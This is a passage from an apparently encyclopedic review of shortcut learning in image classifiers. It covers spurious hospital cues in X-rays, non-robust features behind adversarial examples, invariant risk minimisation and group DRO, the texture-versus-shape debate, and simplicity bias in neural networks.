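|---|---|---|---|
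| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed at the hospitals it was trained on. It scored lower in Indiana with all four unbalanced sets, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The architecture and training procedure were the same each time, so the change in the data must have caused the growing gap.

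Testing at another hospital would not expose some misleading features. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Performance can also fall within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that the AUC of a model for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

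### Useful patterns that people cannot see

People can see hospital markers and grass in images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary images also contain predictive patterns that people can't see. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They proposed that these changes alter real features of the data, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a quirk of the networks.

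For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an adversary could make:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

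A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. It helps on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label. In the terms used for other shifts, it is spurious only if the distributions of interest include tampered images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary classifier and chose a fixed wrong label for each class, such as "dog" for cats. They then altered each picture very slightly until the classifier gave it the wrong label, and stored it with that label. Every picture in the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person.

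They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. If it had learned what cats look like to people, it would have labelled every cat a dog and scored zero. It scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another version, they chose each picture's wrong class at random, so the visible content gave no consistent information about the label. That network scored 63.3 per cent. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3 per cent.

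They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial images. Since the same training procedure produced a fragile network on one dataset and a fairly robust one on another, this is strong evidence that the data affect robustness.

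*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of two replies that tested how far this explanation goes, found that the random version was flawed because its small changes also carried faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier using only robust features scored 23.5 per cent after training on it. The same method scored 6.81 per cent on the version with fixed wrong classes, which is worse than guessing, so the more surprising result held up.

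Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples come from defects in a particular network. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the original network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for changes made by the standard method. He then trained a new network on his examples with fixed wrong labels. Because it mostly learned the visible content, it repeated the wrong labels and was only 2.5 per cent accurate on normal photographs, compared with 23.7 per cent for a network trained on standard examples of the same strength.

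He also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple rule for this task withstands very large changes to the images. But when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong and a network trained until it fitted them, tiny changes could flip its answer on almost any image. Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They argued that non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, and that fixing the defects would not remove that part.

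Later work also suggested that non-robust features may depend partly on the learner. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers are little use to networks trained without labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial examples based on non-robust features and those that are "bugs" as separate categories.

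### Invariant risk minimisation

If misleading correlations cause the failures, a learner needs a way to recognise them. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that developers often discard the information needed to do this when they pool and shuffle data from different sources. If grass appears with cows 90 per cent of the time in one country and 80 per cent in another, the difference is a sign that grass is unreliable. They therefore kept each source separate, calling it an environment, and looked for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

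Their simplest example has one cause and one effect of the quantity to predict, Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is

(1 / (σ² + 1)) · X₁ + (σ² / (σ² + 1)) · X₂.

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments. Ordinary training relies heavily on X₂ because it predicts Y well, but the error can grow without limit if something later changes X₂.

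Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. Split the network into a part Φ that computes features and a readout w that turns them into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the risk in environment e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w being the best possible readout for Φ in every environment e.

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The constraint excludes features that call for different readouts in different environments, as X₂ does.

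This is hard to compute, because checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in three steps. They replaced the strict constraint with a penalty for violating it. They then fixed the readout, since Φ can absorb any change to it. Finally, they reduced the readout to multiplication by the number 1. The practical version, IRMv1, is

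minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Φ now produces the prediction itself. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the predictions are too timid or too confident for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 form one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other, but a random 25 per cent of the labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the colour does not match the label after flipping 20 per cent of the time in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

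The flipped labels make this harder than the cow and camel example, where shape always gave the right label. A model that reads every digit perfectly gets only 75 per cent of the labels right, while one that uses colour alone gets 85 per cent right on average in training. Any learner that only minimises training loss should therefore use colour, regardless of its architecture or how much data it has.

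The IRMv1 penalty can expose a predictor's reliance on colour. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and a predictor outputs +k for one colour and −k for the other. The best k is 0.8 in the environment where colour is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.6 where it is right 80 per cent of the time. IRMv1 penalises this predictor because no single k is best in both environments. A predictor based on shape can avoid the penalty, since its best k is 0.5 in both.

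| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, in theory | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only, in theory | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM reached most of the achievable accuracy without anyone specifying that colour was the problem, but it needed careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, with λ at about 91,000 and a warm-up of 190 steps.

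### Why IRM can fail

Two theoretical papers showed that this success holds only in limited settings. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a linear model, IRM can fail when the training environments do not outnumber the spurious features.

The main idea is to combine unreliable features into one that looks reliable. Suppose there are d spurious features, equally noisy everywhere, and their average values in environment e are y · mₑ, where mₑ is a list of d numbers. Look for weights p such that

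p · mₑ = c for every training environment e,

with the same positive c each time. With E environments, this is E equations in d unknowns. If E is at most d and the equations are independent, they have a solution. The weighted combination then has exactly the same relation to the label in every training environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. It also improves the predictions, so IRM prefers to include it.

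Suppose cows have average scores of 2 for grass and 1 for blue sky in one country, and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for camels. The two scores for cows sum to 3 in both countries. In a third country, where the cow scores are −2 and −1, the sum is −3, so a classifier that relies on it would label cows as camels. Coloured MNIST avoids this problem because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature. Real photographs have many possible spurious features, and developers seldom have as many environments. For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct predictors that almost satisfy the constraint in training but behave like ERM on test data that differ enough from the training data.

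*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) identifies a different weakness, in the step from IRM to IRMv1. Suppose a core feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. A spurious feature agrees with it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other. The label and both features take the values +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error.

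The best predictor using only the core feature outputs ±0.8, with an error of 0.36. Another predictor follows the sign of the core feature but outputs ±0.956 when the two features agree and ±0.294 when they don't. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments, because rescaling its outputs would not reduce its error in either. Its errors are lower, at 0.30 and 0.33, so IRMv1 selects it. If the spurious feature later agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time, its error rises to 0.76, while the core-only predictor's stays at 0.36.

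The original IRM constraint would reject this predictor. When it outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other, so a flexible readout would need to differ between the environments. IRMv1 does not detect this difference because it checks only a single multiplier. In this setup, the false solution exists only if the core feature disagrees with the label less than about 14.6 per cent of the time. The rate in Coloured MNIST is 25 per cent, which is too high for the false solution to exist.

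Small changes to the experiment can also remove the benefit of IRM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version of Coloured MNIST with two colours per class, on which IRM did no better than ERM. Later comparisons on more realistic data were often disappointing too.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

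Each combination of bird and background is a group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of network θ on group g).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Developers need group labels for the training images, but not for new ones. Whether the method helps depends on the choice of groups. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that minimising the worst environment's loss amounts, under mild conditions, to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. Reweighting wouldn't help on Coloured MNIST, because colour predicts the label in both training environments. It can help on Waterbirds, because some of the groups consist entirely of images that break the usual correlation between bird and background.

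Group DRO can still fail when a large network memorises its training set. If the network fits every image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's loss has almost no further effect. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair, both ERM and group DRO fitted the training data almost perfectly but got only 41.1 per cent right on the worst group of test images. That group is typically blond men, the rarest group in training.

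Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. In one method they penalised large parameters much more strongly than usual (10,000 times as strongly on Waterbirds), and in another they stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
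|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ERM much worse on the rarest birds. The network could no longer memorise these exceptions, so it got more of them wrong in order to do well on everything else. Group DRO could not give up accuracy on one group to gain it on others, so it had to learn a rule that worked for every group. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1 to 86.7 per cent. On a sentence-comparison task, group DRO reached 77.7 per cent with early stopping, against 66.0 per cent for ERM, but a stronger penalty did not help.

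Group DRO began as a correction for misleading data, yet on CelebA it achieved nothing until Sagawa and colleagues also restrained the learner.

### Shortcuts need both data and a learner

In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues included both spurious correlations and inductive bias among the causes. They collected examples of failures from many fields, including the hospital X-ray case. They recommended making out-of-distribution tests a routine part of evaluation, because models that rely on shortcuts pass the usual held-out test.

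In their account, a network can learn a shortcut when incidental features of the training data are enough to separate the classes. Training it only to separate the classes doesn't push it to learn anything beyond those features. If grass is enough to identify most cows, for example, training does little to make the network learn their shape as well. Which of these features a network uses depends on which ones its inductive bias makes easy to learn, so one network may rely on a feature that is hard for another to use.

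## Texture or shape in image classifiers (from 2018)

Texture is one of the best-studied examples of a feature that image classifiers easily learn to use. In 2018, researchers reported that standard networks tend to classify an object by its surface pattern, whereas people go by its shape. Many saw this as a flaw in the architecture. Later experiments suggested that training played a larger role, and since 2025 some researchers have argued that part of the result came from the test.

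### The cue-conflict experiment

Before 2018, some evidence suggested that convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape. This conflicted with the usual account, in which early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into parts and then whole objects. Networks could classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on line drawings, which have shape but no texture. But line drawings look very different from the photographs in the training data, so the networks might have failed because the drawings were unfamiliar, not because they lacked texture.

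Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which texture and shape suggest different answers. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, it was often many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to keep the layout of an object photograph but give it the surface patterns of a texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

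Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues converted their answers to the same 16. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, had a shape bias of 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, still often chose the shape.

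### Architecture or training data?

The preference for texture could have come from the convolutional architecture. Every network in the study was convolutional, and very deep, very wide and heavily compressed designs all favoured texture. The small filters in these networks also seem well suited to detecting textures.

But networks might learn to use texture because it works well for classifying the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects. It still included the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the normal version. If small patches are enough, training does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

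To test this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the category. The network limited to small patches scored only 10.0 per cent on the repainted pictures, which suggests that most of the local clues were gone. A normal ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose to 81 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

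This shows that a convolutional network can learn to classify by shape when texture is little help, as in the stylised pictures. The architecture may still be biased towards texture, so a network could favour it when both cues work, as they do in ordinary photographs.

The benefits for robustness were also less clear than the change in shape bias. The network trained only on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary network on most of the distortions tested, though not on blur. But on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its error score was 77.3, about the same as the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together lowered the score to 69.3.

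### How much each part of training matters

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, labeled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. In the cleanest version, each picture was a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture), so the two cues differed only in scale. ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, also needed less data and less time to learn the large letter. So the preference for texture doesn't seem to come from a general difficulty with shape.

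They then varied how networks learn from ImageNet. The table gives the shape bias of ResNet-50 in each comparison.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central crops instead of random crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Random colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| The same with larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Predicting how far a picture has been rotated, instead of its category | 21.9% | 32.3% |
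| Attention layers instead of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |

The first three changes concern augmentation, which means randomly altering training pictures to make them more varied. Standard training cuts out a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. This leaves patches of fur recognisable but often cuts off the animal's outline.

Changing the training objective had smaller and less consistent effects. Learning to predict an image's rotation increased shape bias, but another objective without category labels reduced it to 14.4 per cent. SimCLR, a popular method that trains a network to match altered versions of the same picture, reached 37.0 per cent. Hermann and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier with the same augmentation, and it reached 40.4 per cent, which suggests that SimCLR's score came from the augmentation rather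 than the objective.

Architecture also made some difference. AlexNet generally relied on shape more than ResNet-50 did, and three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from 14.9 to 36.7 per cent. But replacing convolution, the supposed cause, barely changed the result.

Reducing texture bias lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network with a shape bias of 62.2 per cent classified 71.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, down from 76.6 per cent, while its accuracy on sketches of the same categories rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent. Texture is therefore useful for classifying photographs, and it becomes a spurious feature only if the classifier must also handle pictures such as sketches.

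The standard ResNet-50 also extracted much of the shape information in cue-conflict pictures but gave it little weight in its final decision. When Hermann and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from late in the network, it identified the shape 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

They concluded that the data matter most. "Data" here has to include augmentation, which the developer chooses. The order in which a network sees the images also matters. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, then gradually improved. The schedule followed measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. This training raised shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent, and a milder version reached 70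 per cent with slightly higher accuracy than normal training. Applying the same alterations in random order had a weaker effect.

They also tested networks on scenes whose elements form a larger hidden shape. Their most shape-biased network found the shape 36.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3 per cent for one trained on stylised pictures. A high score on the cue-conflict test therefore doesn't guarantee that a network recognises overall shape well.

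In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues described reliance on texture as one of the shortcuts networks learn when trained only to separate classes. Consistent with this, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do.

### Problems with the test

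Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the original observation. They found three faults in the cue-conflict test:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as the contours of individual chairs in a "chair texture".
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture category gets an advantage.
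- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

The rows of bottles in the 2018 experiment are a good example of the first problem, because each bottle has a recognisable outline. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that their textures could contain local shapes. The icons are probably a smaller problem, because people often chose the shape even when told to use texture.

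Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree, from reliance, which is how much accuracy it loses when a cue is missing. A network might follow a conspicuous texture when cues conflict but hardly need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph. Preference matters when out-of-distribution images put a familiar texture on the wrong object, and reliance matters when they lack texture, for example because the camera was blurry. *The Shape of Events* (2026) adopts this distinction, describing a network's higher cue-conflict score as a shift in preference and not as proof that it relies less on texture.

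### Removing one cue at a time

To measure how much classifiers rely on each cue, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly keeps edges. They cut the photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names, with a button for photographs they couldn't recognise.

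The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. The basic ResNet-50 used only cropping and flipping as augmentation. The modern version had the same architecture but trained for longer, with much more augmentation.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
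| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 97.7% |
| Vision transformer pretrained on captioned pictures | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic network kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, 88 per cent depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

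Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues proposed part of this idea in 2018, the same year as the cue-conflict test. Their paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, suggested that networks use some local features of an object's shape but not its overall form. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up from the same group, networks clearly have access to local contours but seem to have no access to global shape. Supporters of the texture and local-shape explanations largely agree that standard networks depend on small parts of the image.

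The gap between 28 and 62 per cent again shows how much training can change the behaviour of a network with a fixed architecture, but it may overstate the change in how the network recognises objects. The modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network has already seen pictures with abrupt rectangular edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test pictures could affect their results. Going by their list of training settings, every network trained with CutMix kept more accuracy without local shape than every network trained without it. This adds to the concern, but it is only suggestive because the networks differ in many other ways.

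The edges between shuffled pieces cause some of the loss, but not all of it. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0 per cent of its accuracy. It kept 6.9 per cent when they shuffled the pieces. The scoring rule also mattered a little. They counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above one half, and taking the most probable category instead raised the 28 per cent to 36.

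The alterations also differed in strength, which is a more basic problem. On scales where the original picture scores 1, the smoothing filter reduced texture to about 0.52, while the 6-by-6 shuffle reduced shape to about 0.18. The networks may have lost more accuracy without local shape partly because the shuffle removed more information.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 networks trained on different kinds of image. Those trained on everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most medical datasets, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images depended on texture more than the others, probably because categories such as farmland and housing look like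 repeating patterns from above.

The medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch with the same architecture and basic augmentation, so differences in the images and tasks most likely explain their different feature biases. Some biases from ImageNet pretraining carried over. When texture or colour was suppressed, satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20 per cent less accuracy than those trained from scratch. Encouraging shape bias everywhere would be a mistake, since texture may be a core feature of farmland.

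### Replies in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further faults in the original test. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in the pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues also noted that a network with 8 per cent of answers matching the shape and 2 per cent matching the texture gets the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 per cent, although the second recognises both cues far better. Restricting answers to a few categories hides poor recognition of the cues. When they allowed every ImageNet category, convolutional networks identified the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent.

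Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. A network scores 1/r on a picture if it ranks the correct category r-th. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. By this measure, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The new pictures are clearer, but they no longer put shape and texture in conflict. The test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, and the result depends on how easy the chosen shapes and textures are. A network could do well on both cues and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

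Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, addressed the unequal strength of Burgert's alterations. They measured how well simple, hand-designed image features separate the categories, using

J = spread between categories / spread within categories,

and defined the damage done by an alteration as

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures).

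They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's conclusion.

Matching the damage is an improvement, but it may not explain why the result reversed. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which bends contours without cutting them. Even at the example settings they chose before matching the damage, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Blurring also removes some fine contours, so part of the loss they attribute to texture may come from local shape. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and features they used.

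In the same study, transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both alterations. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so the gap may not be due to architecture. When Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with attention and kept the training settings the same, the preference for texture hardly changed.

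## The preference for simple features (from 2020)

Colour, texture and background are useful to a classifier and easy to extract. Since 2020, many researchers have explained shortcuts by simplicity bias, a general tendency of trained networks to fit their data with simple functions or easily extracted features. This explanation attributes shortcuts largely to the network, but it also requires the spurious feature to be the simpler one in the data.

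### An explanation for success

Researchers first used the preference for simple features to explain why networks are accurate on new data. This accuracy was a puzzle because a large network can memorise its whole training set, even if the labels are random. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared training on real images with training on noise. On real images, the networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual examples.

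Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, offered a reason that doesn't depend on the training procedure. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same function. They argued that far more settings produce simple functions, meaning those with short descriptions, than complex ones. A search through the parameters will then probably end at a simple function that fits the data. If the true relation is simple too, the network generalises.

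But the simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut. For example, "green means cow" is simpler than any description of a cow's outline.

### What counts as simple

The word has at least four meanings in this research:

- Low frequency: the output changes slowly as the input changes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use a related measure. They draw a line between two training examples and add up how much the output rises and falls along it.
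- Short description: a short computer program can compute the function.
- Near-linear: the boundary between the classes has few straight pieces.
- Learned early: the network picks up the rule after few training steps or from few examples.

A threshold on brightness is simple in all four senses, but a rule can be simple in one sense and complex in another. For example, one rule might assign a string of 16 bits to class A if it contains an even number of ones. This rule fits in a sentence, but flipping any bit changes the answer, so the function has a very high frequency and no straight boundary comes close to it. Anyone who says that networks prefer simple rules therefore has to choose a measure of simplicity beforehand, because otherwise "simple" may just mean whatever the network learned.

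### One simple feature against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. They built artificial data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some need more complicated boundaries than others. For the simplest feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds, and a 7-slab feature takes six. Each example had one simpler feature and 49 more complex ones.

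They also made a version with pictures, each joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck.

To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled one part of each test example by replacing it with the same part of another example chosen at random. This destroys that part's relation to the label and leaves the rest unchanged. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is no better than chance.

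| Simpler part | More complex part | Score with simpler part scrambled | Score with complex part scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks did not use the complex features. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the artificial data, and for four standard image classifiers on the pictures. It also held when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one.

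The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the artificial data, the same kinds of network reached 100 per cent accuracy using the remaining features. One image classifier identified 95.4 per cent of the photographs correctly without the digit.

They also proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units. In this case the label y is +1 or −1, and an example has d coordinates. The first, x₁, equals y. The second, x₂, is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, at random, for positive ones. The others are noise. After a few training steps, with high probability, each unit's weights on the two useful coordinates are roughly

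|w₁| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂| at most of order 1/(√(dk) · log d).

The weight on x₁ is therefore larger by a factor of at least about √d. This happens because the first training step moves each weight roughly in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate. The average is 1 for x₁ but 0 for x₂, because the positive and negative values cancel. Once the network relies on x₁, the loss is close to zero, so there is little gradient for learning x₂ as well.

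The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each of the 7-slabs could predict all of them. The networks got about 94 to 95 per cent of new examples right, but only 50 per cent when the linear feature was scrambled. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not help. Training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, so the networks had presumably memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, like the third rule in the cow and camel example. Simplicity bias can thus reduce accuracy on ID data too.

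Shah and colleagues suggest that neural networks fail out of distribution because they prefer simple features (simplicity bias) and spurious features tend to be simple. Their experiments support the first claim, but they state the second as a hypothesis. They also designed the features in their experiments to differ in complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

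### Ease of extraction against predictiveness

In real data, an easy feature is often only moderately reliable, so it matters how much reliability a network gives up to use one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this with 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a linear classifier can read, and the other 16 carried a hard one, which depends on combinations of bits and needs at least one hidden layer. They fixed the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90 per cent and varied the easy feature's from 50 to 100 per cent.

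When the easy feature was nearly useless, the networks used the hard one. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time, they relied mainly on that feature, even though it was wrong twice as often as the hard one. The networks had only 256 training examples, so these exact figures may not apply to larger datasets.

Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to anticipate the preference before training. They made pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, passed them through untrained networks with random parameters, and trained a linear classifier to recover each feature from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied more on colour than shape, and more on shape than texture. The feature they relied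 on less was sometimes harder to recover after training than before.

The order of shape and texture here is the reverse of what researchers found in networks trained on ImageNet. How easily a network can extract a feature therefore depends on the pictures, and the textures in this experiment were small patterns on isolated shapes.

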